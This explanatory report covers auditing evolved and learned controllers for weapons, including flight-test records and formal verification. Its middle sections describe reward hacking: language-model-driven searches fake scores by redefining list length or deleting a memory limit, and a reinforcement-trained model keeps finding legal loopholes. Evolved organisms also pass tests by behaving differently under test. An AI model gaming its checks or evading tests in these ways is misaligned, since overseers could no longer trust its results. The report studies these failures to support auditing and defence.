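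Dantas and colleagues stopped a training episode whenever a higher-priority node took over. Their reward is positive when the team is in a better position than its opponents, and it can be negative when the team is in a worse one. Stopping early therefore reduces the total reward for a winning team, but it can protect a losing team from further negative rewards. A network trained this way could learn to trigger the collision-avoidance node whenever a fight was going badly. Dantas and colleagues do not report that this happened, but an auditor could check how often the safety nodes took over during training, and whether they did so more often when the team was losing.

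## Why do evolved rules exploit gaps in the score and the simulator?

A controller that triggered its collision-avoidance node to escape a losing fight would be gaining points in a way that does not serve the designers' purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking requires no intention, because a genetic algorithm copies whatever scored well.

One rule set that exploits an error in the score can take over a population quickly. Suppose 99 rule sets out of 100 earn 70 points each, and one earns 100 because of an error in the scoring formula. If selection is proportional to score, the ratio of that rule set's copies to the others grows by a factor of 100/70 = 1.43 per generation. Ignoring mutation and recombination, its copies make up half the population after 13 generations.

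Exploits are also often easier to reach than real solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them, includes this among its main arguments. In one harmless case, two researchers evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by balancing two sensors, but many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. That design needs finely balanced settings, while a very large share of all possible settings produces spinning, so random changes are much more likely to produce a robot that spins. In a combat simulation, "fire at every contact" is similarly easier to reach than "fire only after identification", which works only if several rules are right at once.

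The collection can't show how common exploits are, because the organisers chose 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits". But they think a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is probably the most common source of surprise in the field.

The score may reward something other than success, and an error in the simulator can make a bad action look good. A gap can also arise when the test conditions differ from the conditions of use.

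### A gap in the score: the empty list

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. Its fitness function counts how many tests a candidate repair passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order:

xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ for every i

GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only that neighbouring numbers in the output were in order, so an empty list passed. The test writers had not thought to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, because no human programmer would have left them out.

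Legal limits written as conditions have the same weakness as the hold-fire rule. A rule set that never classifies anything as civilian, for example, cannot break a ban on firing at contacts classified as civilian. If the rules control when the classifier runs, and running it takes time or loses points, selection will favour rule sets that skip it.

In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test, with nothing to compare against, then gave every candidate a perfect score. A combat score could fail in a similar way if it counts civilian harm only when the system's own sensors record it and the rules control where those sensors point. The rules could then lower the count by turning the sensors away after each shot. The count should come from the simulator's own record of events, which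 the rules cannot alter.

### A gap in the simulator: the force that rolled over to zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the braking of aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how much pressure to apply to them. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately returned nearly perfect controllers, even for heavy bombers.

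Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. The winning controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, and such numbers "roll over" to zero. For example, a counter that holds values up to 65,535 stores 65,540 as 4. So the simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as no force, and a landing that would have been extremely dangerous in reality scored as perfectly gentle.

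A simulator error that would otherwise only make scores less accurate can determine the result of an evolutionary search, because the search keeps the candidates that benefit from it most. Feldt's simulator may have been accurate for every braking force an engineer would have tried. It failed only at extreme values, which selection favoured.

Shortcuts that make a simulator faster are one source of such errors. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for simpler bodies. The search produced robots of only a few cells. Because the time steps were long, the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed the cells out, which added energy that carried the robots across the floor. The researchers had to change the time-step calculation, the minimum body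 size and the damping. Developers of combat simulators have the same reason to take shortcuts.

### A gap in the test conditions: organisms that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate, cope with harmful mutations. He didn't want them to also get faster at copying themselves, so after every mutation the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

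Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms passed the test by not copying themselves when they received those inputs, and they copied quickly everywhere else. They didn't need to know they were being tested, because the test deleted all fast mutants except those that happened to slow down on those inputs, and over time only those fast mutants remained.

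Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, at random. Ten tests would catch all but one in 1,024 of the organisms that performed the tasks half the time, but would miss 90 per cent of those that performed them once in 100 times. Checking a hard constraint on a sample of cases can miss rare violations in the same way.

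Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment, instead of using a separate test. He deleted any organism as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

If a test of weapons rules decides which candidates survive, it becomes part of the selection. If developers always use the same approval scenarios and discard every rule set that breaks a limit in them, the survivors may include rule sets that break the limit only in other situations. SAMUEL-style rule sets choose among actions partly at random, so they could also pass by luck, as Ofria's later organisms did.

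The successful repair is harder to copy for weapons. Ofria could let a violation begin in the normal environment and then delete the organism without doing harm, but a weapon that attacks a civilian in use has already done the harm. For limits that a run-time filter can check, the filter's log of blocked actions is a reasonable substitute because it records attempts in real conditions before they cause damage. The log misses any violations that the filter can't recognise.

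### How SAMUEL's plans coped with changed conditions

Grefenstette and colleagues measured what happens when training conditions are too narrow. They trained plans in one version of their missile-evasion simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. Every ten generations, the program rescored the best fifth of the population on 100 new training episodes and tested the winner on 100 episodes in the test version. The researchers ran each combination of versions 20 times for 200 generations and compared the averages.

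They first compared two ways of starting an episode. With fixed starts, the missile always began at the same distance and speed, aimed straight at the plane, and only the direction it came from changed. With variable starts, the distance and speed varied by up to 20 per cent and the heading by up to 72 degrees either way.

Plans trained on fixed starts did well on fixed starts and much worse on variable ones. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest this is because a plan can rely on timing alone when the missile's initial speed never changes. For example, it can wait three steps and then turn hard, which fails when the missile is faster or slower. The search was still working correctly when it produced such a plan, because the plan was good under the training conditions.

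Plans trained on variable starts improved more slowly. Early in training, they did worse on fixed starts than on variable ones, probably because few training episodes had started in exactly that way. By the end they did well on both.

The researchers then tested the best plan from each run in 21 environments that moved in small steps from fixed to variable starts, with 200 episodes in each. The plans trained on fixed starts performed steadily worse as the starts became more varied. The other plans performed well throughout, and were slightly worse than the fixed-start plans only when the test used exactly the fixed starts. Broader training had slowed their learning somewhat and slightly lowered their peak performance.

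The second comparison was between plans trained with perfect sensors and plans trained with noisy ones. The noise was a random error added to the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of each sensor's range. For heading that is 36 degrees, so a true heading of 66 degrees could easily appear as 90. Plans trained with perfect sensors did poorly when the sensors were noisy, but plans trained with noise did not do significantly worse when it was removed.

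Grefenstette and colleagues conclude that if a simulator can't match the world exactly, too little regularity is better than regularities the world lacks. This advice is sound and easy to follow, but the experiments support it only for differences that the designers thought of. The "world" was the same simulator with different settings, and the broader training covered exactly the range that the tests used. Nobody tested the plans against something missing from the simulator.

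The experiments also measured only escapes and didn't test whether the rules complied with a limit. Varied training removes shortcuts that depend on one speed or a clean signal, but it doesn't remove a shortcut that works in every condition, such as firing without identifying the target when the score doesn't penalize it.

### When a language model writes the mutations

Random mutation finds exploits only by chance, but a language model can write one in a single edit because it has learned how scoring programs work from a great deal of human code. Systems such as FAMOU, which evolves strategies for a contest between teams of vehicles, already use language models to write edits, so experience with similar systems in other fields is relevant.

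The broadest account is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, in which Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, and published several papers. Reward hacking was a frequent cause of failure, and one participant reported that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

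In one experiment, a program defined a new kind of list and redefined its "length" so that the scoring code received a false figure. AlphaEvolve does not allow candidates to edit the scoring code, but that protection wasn't enough because the scoring code had to handle objects the candidate supplied.

The developers added an assistant that checked each experiment for known types of exploit before it started. It caught many, but new ones still appeared during the runs. Participants responded by running a short experiment, examining the results, correcting the score and starting again. Bäuerle and colleagues rely on interviews and messages and give no figure for how many experiments failed this way. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) reports that the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the set-up until the score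 matched the mathematical goal.

Some exploits depend on how often a program checks a condition. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" that included cases where a condition had to hold everywhere but the program checked it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the program checks it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos²(10πx) − 0.1 equals 0.9 at every one of those points and −0.1 halfway between them. A combat simulator also checks its limits at separate moments. If it tests once a second whether the system has entered a forbidden area, a rule set that crosses a corner of the area in half a second can have a recorded violation rate of zero.

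The closest parallel to a legal limit is the memory limit in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The paper describes a search for programs that select which parts of a text a language model keeps in its working memory. The programs had to discard 88 per cent. Two of the four runs reported a score of 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the model achieves when it discards nothing. The winning programs were discarding nothing, because a mutation had deleted the few characters of code that cut the list down to the permitted length. The scoring program did not check whether candidates respected the limit.

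When the researchers enforced the limit, the same two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.5 of an evolved program from their earlier work. As long as a program kept everything, its method of choosing what to keep had no effect on its score, so selection could not improve that method. Developers therefore need to run the search again after closing a gap.

A score can also mislead because it is noisy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that detect misuse of a language model. The search covered about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the starting design and the best achievable performance. But the researchers believe a large early improvement came mostly from luck, and the final designs improved less on separate test data than on the score that guided the search.

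The top score can overstate performance even without an exploit. If 100 rule sets would each win 60 per cent of episodes in the long run, and the program scores each on 20 episodes, the top scorer will typically win about 17, or 85 per cent. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging several runs of each design. They also found reward hacking in a related search for test inputs. The search sometimes favoured inputs that crashed the server, because the score counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure mitigated this. They recommend starting with small searches and tracking measures that the search does not optimise, since a gap between those measures and the score is a warning sign.

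### Screening candidates before they reproduce

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system designed to stop exploits from spreading. After the scoring program has evaluated a candidate, a second language model reads the candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars rejected candidates from becoming parents.

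Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a standard puzzle: place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known answers are around 2.636. Without screening, the more capable of two language models produced programs that scored over 10 billion. With screening, Vesper rejected 7.8 per cent of that model's candidates in one configuration and 16.6 per cent in another. It rejected none of the other model's candidates. The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit scores more often. This is plausible, but a test of two models on one puzzle is weak evidence for a general rule.

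The benefit of screening is also less clear than the paper suggests. The paper says screening improved the stronger model's results, but in its figures the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without screening in one configuration, and slightly lower with screening in the other. The paper also doesn't report how many exploits the screening model missed.

Exploits are unusually easy to spot in the puzzle. The circles' combined area can't exceed the area of the square, so the radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88, and anyone can reject a score of 10 billion without reading the code. A combat score has no such limit, so a rule set that wins 85 per cent of its episodes by exploiting an error looks the same as one that wins just as often without doing so.

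Screening also adds selection, as Ofria's test did. It removes rules whose exploits the second model detects, but rules whose exploits it misses can become parents. Screening is still an improvement, provided that nobody assumes a population that has passed is free of exploits.

### Can developers patch each gap once they find it?

Developers can reply that these exploits matter little, because an exploit in a simulator harms nobody and shows them what to fix. There is good evidence for this view. In the GenProg experiments, changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. The memory researchers closed their gap by checking how many items each program kept. Feldt's discovery also contributed to a new branch of software testing, in which engineers use evolutionary search to look for faults.

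Those patches worked under favourable conditions. The exploits were easy to spot because the scores were too good or the behaviour was absurd. The developers could state exactly what they had meant, such as "keep 12 per cent", and a program could check it every time. Rerunning the search was also practical.

Fixing one gap may not be enough, because the search can find another. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved, so Krcah instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The new winners were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air, and their scores were almost ten times higher. In another project, physicists asked William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the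 atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had not ruled out. The physicists corrected the model, but the search found another physically impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied repeated patching more systematically. They simulated 32 real sets of rules, such as airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to get the best outcome under the rules. Without being told to look for loopholes, it rediscovered ones corresponding to 61 per cent of the missing amendments. After each successful exploit, the system added a written rule against it.

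In five of the simulations, Liu and colleagues continued this for 100 rounds. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later strategies used the same mechanism as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the new rules. Penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but did little to reduce the total number of loopholes the model found.

This is a warning about limits written in words, but it applies less directly to evolved rules. Liu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary method, which found 53 per cent of the historical loopholes. Many of its exploits stopped working soon after patches began to accumulate, while those from reinforcement learning lasted much longer. Language models also acted as the institutions and judged the results, so the study shows how exploits and patches can develop in response to each other, but not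 how often real regulators would fail to keep up.

Patching works less well when violations are rare, because developers can't fix violations they haven't seen. Rule set C from the penalty example breaks the limit once in 1,000 episodes and scores 78, which looks like ordinary progress over the compliant rule set's 70. A developer who watches 50 recorded episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a violation. Confirming that a patch worked is also slow, because the developers have to repeat the long test of the finalist after every new search.

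Repeated patching can also leave only the exploits that developers don't notice. Suppose a simulator has ten gaps, and developers would notice the effects of nine. They close those nine as they find them, and after each fix the search moves to the next best route to a high score. When the tests show no more problems, the search may have settled on the tenth gap. The final rule set can therefore contain a serious exploit even after a long record of successful patches.

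The other difficulty is finding something to compare the simulator with. Feldt could recognise a braking force of zero as nonsense because the physics of stopping an aircraft is well understood. Weapon developers can check some parts of a combat simulator in the same way, by measuring how an aircraft turns or how a sensor performs on a test range. But they can't stage a real war to see how civilians move under fire or how an enemy disguises its vehicles. An exploit that depends on an error in how the simulator models such behaviour would produce believable scores and recordings.

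Trials with real equipment reduce the problem, but they too cover only a narrow range of conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signal frequencies apart, so there was no simulator to exploit. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but it depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

Developers can still follow Grefenstette and colleagues' advice to vary whatever they are unsure of, including how civilians behave and how often the classifier is wrong. They can also record every exploit they find and how they closed it. An auditor should ask for that record. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve ran into exploits frequently, so a weapon developer who reports none has probably not looked hard enough.

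## How much can reading and testing evolved rules reveal?

A record of past exploits covers only the ones that developers noticed. An auditor can look for others by reading the evolved rules or testing them.

### Readable rules, unreadable behaviour

Suppose a controller built like SAMUEL sorts each contact by status (unidentified, military or civilian) and by distance (near or far). It has three rules:

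| Rule | Condition | Action | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unidentified and far | Move closer | 300 |
| B | Military and near | Fire | 900 |
| C | Civilian, near or far | Turn away | 600 |

A reviewer who checked these rules one at a time would probably approve all three. Rule A gathers information before any shot, in the spirit of Article 57. Rule B fires only at military contacts, and rule C avoids civilians.

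Now an unidentified contact appears in the distance. Rule A moves the system closer, and soon the contact is near but still unidentified. No rule fully matches that situation, so the program uses partial matches, as SAMUEL does. Rule A matches on status, while B and C match on distance, so all three are tied. The program then picks one at random in proportion to strength, and the chance of firing is 900/(300 + 900 + 600), or 50 per cent. Rule A has therefore led the system into a situation where the rule set breaks the hold-fire specification half the time.

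A fourth rule that holds fire on near, unidentified contacts would close the gap, but the reviewer has to find the gap first. In this example, the reviewer can find it by listing six situations and seeing that the rules fully cover only four, but SAMUEL's sensors had over 25 million combinations. The rules' strengths matter too, because if further training halved those of A and C, the chance of firing would rise to two in three without any change in the rules' wording.

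In other systems the order of the rules determines what each one does. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes a program that evolves rule sets for people to inspect. One of its rule sets predicts whether an intensive-care patient's blood pressure will be low, normal or high, and it uses the first rule that applies. Rule 6 labels every remaining patient with an average pressure below 97.53 as "normal", so only patients with high pressure reach rule 10, which predicts "high" if the pressure has varied little. Rule 10 can seem wrong when read alone, because a healthy patient's pressure can be steady too. Deleting rule 6 would change which patients rule 10 labels as "high". Rules 7, 12 and 16 can never take effect, because earlier, broader rules catch every case they cover.

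Emergency physicians found these rules meaningful, but the rule set had a false positive rate of 39 per cent. Expert approval of the wording is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules perform.

### What gets lost in translation

Evolved conditions are often awkward to read, so it is natural to ask an expert for a plain-English version. Shahrzad and colleagues did this for a rule set that recommends medication for hospital patients with diabetes. In the expert's version, rule 6 recommends insulin for patients aged 30 to 60 who came in as emergencies and are not Asian, among other conditions.

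The printed conditions do not match that version. One of them is:

(age 30–40) ≤ 0.47 × (age 50–60)

Each term is 1 if the patient is in that age group and 0 if not. For a patient of 35 the condition becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so rule 6 never applies to people in their thirties. Another condition is:

0.03 × (Hispanic) ≤ 0.76 × (emergency room)

For a patient who is not Hispanic, the left side is 0, and the condition holds regardless of how the patient was admitted. The printed rule therefore requires emergency admission only for Hispanic patients, while the English version requires it for everyone. Shahrzad and colleagues use this rule to show how readable rules expose possible racial bias. They discuss the condition about Asian patients, but the English version does not show the one about Hispanic patients.

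A legal reviewer of a weapon would probably work from a translation like this. Checking the translation takes little work. It means writing the English version as a program too, running it and the original rule on the same inputs, and looking at every case where they differ.

### Size, redundancy and editing

The simplest evolved rules are easy for anyone to understand. EVOTER's solution to the standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart has one rule and a default: push left if 0.11 × (cart velocity)³ is less than 0.87 × (pole angle), otherwise push right. But even this rule gives only the next push, so a reader needs the equations of motion or a simulation to learn whether the pole stays up.

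A rule set for preventing deaths from heart failure was much longer, at 47 rules. Shahrzad and colleagues cut it to 29 by removing every rule that had not applied to any of 300 sample cases. On average, only about four rules were active in each case, which makes individual decisions easier to follow. But there are 23,751 ways to choose four rules from 29, and 300 cases can include at most 300 of them. Shahrzad and colleagues call the shorter set functionally equivalent to the original, though the samples support this only for those 300 cases.

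Much of the clutter is redundancy, which helps the search. If two rules do the same job, a mutation that ruins one does little harm, so rule sets with spare copies tend to survive. Designers can reduce it by scoring brevity. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports results on three sets of medical data. Rule sets evolved for accuracy alone averaged between 47 and 181 conditions, depending on the data. When brevity was a second objective, the averages fell to between 3 and 11. The change in accuracy on familiar kinds of data ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 5.

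This is a good result, and it suggests that much of the length of evolved rule sets is avoidable. However, Kodavanti and colleagues counted conditions and did not test whether people understood the shorter sets better. For weapons, favoring short rule sets also tends to remove exceptions that protect rare kinds of objects, because these exceptions add conditions but barely improve average accuracy. Designers would have to protect such exceptions from the search.

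The main purpose of *NeuroRule* is to evolve a readable copy of a neural network. An auditor could use the same method on an opaque controller, but the copy only approximates the original, so a copy that holds fire is not evidence that the network does. The approximation usually got worse when the researchers evolved the copy without the network's original data.

Shahrzad and colleagues suggest that experts could also edit evolved rules by hand, deleting biased conditions or adding safety limits, but they did not test this. The blood-pressure rules show why an edited rule set needs testing from the beginning, even after a one-line change. In much longer programs, such as FAMOU's, reading alone is unlikely to catch an interaction like the one between rules A and B.

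### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a rule set breaks a specification in a share p of episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance that n of them contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. With 3,000 clean episodes, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, the same as the violation rate of rule set C in the penalty example. The auditor needs three million clean episodes to support a rate below one in a million. One violation in 3,000 episodes raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

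The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and weapon tests can easily break them:

- The episodes must come from the conditions of use. If 5 per cent of real situations are of a kind that the tests leave out, the true rate could be above 5 per cent after any number of clean runs.
- The episodes must be independent. Three thousand runs that repeat 30 scenarios with trivial changes are worth little more than 30 runs, for which the bound is about 10 per cent.
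- The controller must stay fixed. Clean runs from last month's version do not count towards this month's.
- Nobody may have used the same tests to choose the rule set.

The auditor also has to count opportunities to break a rule, rather than episodes. If an unidentified contact appears in one episode out of 50, then 3,000 episodes contain 60 opportunities to break the hold-fire rule. The bound on violations per opportunity is 3/60, or 5 per cent, which is much less reassuring than the bound per episode for a commander who expects many unidentified contacts on the next mission.

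The same arithmetic holds for the 18 rules removed from the heart-failure set. Even if the 300 samples were ideal, a rule that applied to none of them might still apply to as many as 1 per cent of future patients.

### Choosing the winner on the same tests

Suppose a search produces 1,000 rule sets that each break a limit in 1 per cent of episodes, and the developers test each one on 500 episodes. The chance that a rule set shows no violations is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so about seven of the 1,000 will show none. The developers pick one of the seven and truthfully report no violations in 500 episodes. An auditor who applies the 3/n rule concludes that the violation rate is below 0.6 per cent, when it is 1 per cent.

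If the auditor knows how many candidates the developers tested, a correction is possible. With k candidates, the chance that at least one with a violation rate of p or more passes is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

p ≈ (3 + ln k)/n

For 1,000 candidates and 500 episodes, the bound is about 2 per cent, which is safely above the true rate. The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates. For the 20,000 evaluations in a search on SAMUEL's scale, 3,000 clean episodes each would support a bound of 0.43 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. But the correction requires new random episodes for every candidate. If the search reuses the same 3,000 scenarios, later candidates can adapt to them, and no simple formula can correct the estimate. It is safer to keep a separate set of tests and use it once, on the finalist.

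The number of searches developers ran also matters, and they may not think to report it. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that use a language model to evolve programs, running each 40 times on five tasks. Papers in the field usually report one to three runs. On one task, planning data transfers, the method that looked worst after one run looked best after 40.

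On another task, scheduling database transactions, the expected best score of one method rose from 4,766 for a single run to 21,277 for 40. The increase came from two runs whose programs scheduled only one of the 100 transactions, which the checker accepted because it did not test whether all 100 were there. A team that made three runs would have had about an 85 per cent chance of missing this exploit. Running more searches therefore gives developers more chances to discover a fault in the checker, but it also makes the winning program more likely to depend on one.

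### Searching for failures

Random tests find rare failures slowly, so auditors can search for them instead. A genetic algorithm can evolve the test scenarios, as Hillis evolved tests for sorting procedures, while the rule set stays fixed. Each scenario consists of starting positions, the timing of events and sensor errors, and scores well if it brings the rule set close to breaking the specification.

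The search works much better if a near miss scores differently from an uneventful run. For a forbidden area, the score can use the shortest distance between the area a shot affects and the boundary. For the three-rule controller, it can use the highest probability of firing at an unidentified contact. The tester would then notice the 50 per cent chance even in runs where the system happened not to fire.

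Adaptive stress testing adds a preference for likely failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the test as a game in which a reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances, such as another pilot's manoeuvres, at each time step. In outline, its reward for a run is:

R = (a bonus for a failure, or −d if there is none) + Σ log p(xₜ)

Here d is how far the run stayed from failure, and p(xₜ) is the probability density of the disturbance at time t. The second part steers the search away from implausible sequences of events. The program needs only to run the simulator and control its random numbers, without access to the internals of the system under test.

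Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, an American system that instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

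In one kind of failure, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs and all received instructions to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. Each message came from a procedure that works for two aircraft, much as rules A, B and C each look sensible alone. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The 18 per cent comes from a search that deliberately steered each encounter towards disaster, so it is not a failure rate. Many of the failures the search found occurred only when pilots flew in ways they almost never do. In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X failed about 1.7 times in 10,000. Auditors need both kinds of figure, but they can't pool the two sets of runs, because the 3/n bound requires random episodes.

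The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for cases where ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. They found such cases from 10 of the situations. The reverse search, for cases where only TCAS failed, found them from 22. ACAS X was safer overall, but it had some new failures. An auditor could run the same comparison whenever developers replace an evolved rule set with a better-scoring one.

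When a search finds no failures, Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether none exist or the search missed them. The number of failures they found kept rising with computing time, so shorter searches had missed some. A search also can't find failures that the simulator rules out, and their simulator assumed sensors without noise and pilots who followed every instruction after a fixed delay. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that neither stress tests nor estimates of failure probability guarantee how a system will perform.

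Stress testing developed for airliners needs some care when applied to weapons. The designers of ACAS X could reasonably tolerate a failure that requires a one-in-a-billion coincidence, because nobody is trying to cause it. But an enemy who learns that a certain pattern makes a weapon fire on civilians may produce that pattern on purpose. An auditor should therefore run the search a second time without favoring likely events, at least for anything an enemy controls.

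### What flight tests have shown

The best public evidence from real aircraft is about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not evolution. It is relevant because those controllers were also developed in simulators and testers checked them against written rules.

The main programme is the US military's Air Combat Evolution, which used learned controllers to fly the X-62A research aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the controllers learned to fight through "billions" of simulated runs. Early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added one before the live fights. In September 2023 the X-62A began mock fights against a human-piloted F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet.

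The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* quotes Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying there were "no violations of the training rules", which set out the airmen's safety and ethical norms. A Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) lists what the team tested for, including collision avoidance, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the controller. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights.

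This is an achievement, since machine learning had previously been barred from flight-critical systems as too risky, but the statistical sample is small. Kohler counts 21 test flights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. A clean record over 21 flights would support a violation rate below about 13 per cent per flight. Even that estimate is too favourable, because the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing, so the flights did not test one fixed controller.

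Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* concludes from the clean record that the AI "flew just as safely as a human pilot", but the record is too short to support that. Valpiani mentioned dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over several decades, which is a very low rate given how often those aircraft fly. A short campaign would almost certainly have been free of collisions even if the controller were many times more dangerous than a human pilot.

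Later tests have added aircraft and tasks, but few figures on compliance. Aerospace America reports that at least five learned controllers flew in about half a dozen live flights in the 2025 missile-evasion project on the X-62A. The crew took over when a controller dodged the simulated missile, was hit, or exceeded safety parameters, but the article doesn't give a count for each. Some manoeuvres surprised the pilots. To go left, one controller banked right and pushed the nose over, leaving the crew floating in their seats. Nothing suggests that this broke a rule, but people who can't anticipate a manoeuvre will find it hard to judge in time whether to intervene.

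*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a separate test of a run-time filter, which kept the X-62A within its limits at all 14 test points in September 2024, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Because a human was flying, the test doesn't show how a learned controller would behave with the filter. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes April 2026 tests of safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users, but gives no figures for violations.

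Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. DARPA (2026) announced in July that a learned controller was flying a converted standard F-16 under human supervision. In Europe, Helsing's Centaur agent flew a Saab Gripen E against another crewed Gripen in May and June 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that Centaur issued fire commands, which Breaking Defense describes as cues for the pilot to fire.

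The rules in these tests mostly concern positions, distances and lines of fire, which a program can measure. The published accounts do not describe any test of whether a controller could tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. They also do not give the number of engagements flown with each version of the software, which an auditor would need to apply the 3/n bound to that version.

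## What can formal verification prove about an evolved controller?

Formal verification can show that a controller never breaks a specification for any input the model covers, whereas a clean test record can only put an upper bound on how often it does. If the inputs are coarse enough, a program can try them all. SAMUEL's 25 million combinations of sensor readings would not take a modern computer long. Fuzzy controllers take continuous inputs, which have infinitely many possible values, so checking them requires algebra.

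### How a controller becomes a formula

Suppose a small fuzzy controller has one input, the confidence c, from 0 to 1, that a contact is military. Its output is a "fire bid", and the system fires if the bid is above 0.5. The controller has three rules: at low confidence (c = 0) the bid is 0, at medium confidence (c = 0.5) it is 0.2, and at high confidence (c = 1) it is 1. Between those points the controller blends the two nearest rules, so the bid follows two straight lines:

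b(c) = 0.4c, for c from 0 to 0.5
b(c) = 1.6c − 0.6, for c from 0.5 to 1

The specification is that the system never fires when c is below 0.9. To check it, a program looks for a violation, which is any value of c that satisfies:

0 ≤ c < 0.9 and b(c) > 0.5

On the first line the bid never exceeds 0.2, so there is no solution. On the second, the bid exceeds 0.5 whenever c is above 0.6875. One solution is the counterexample c = 0.8, where the bid is 0.68. A reviewer could easily have missed it, because "medium confidence, low bid" sounds cautious. If the designers raise the firing threshold from 0.5 to 0.84, the formula has no solution, which proves that the controller meets the specification.

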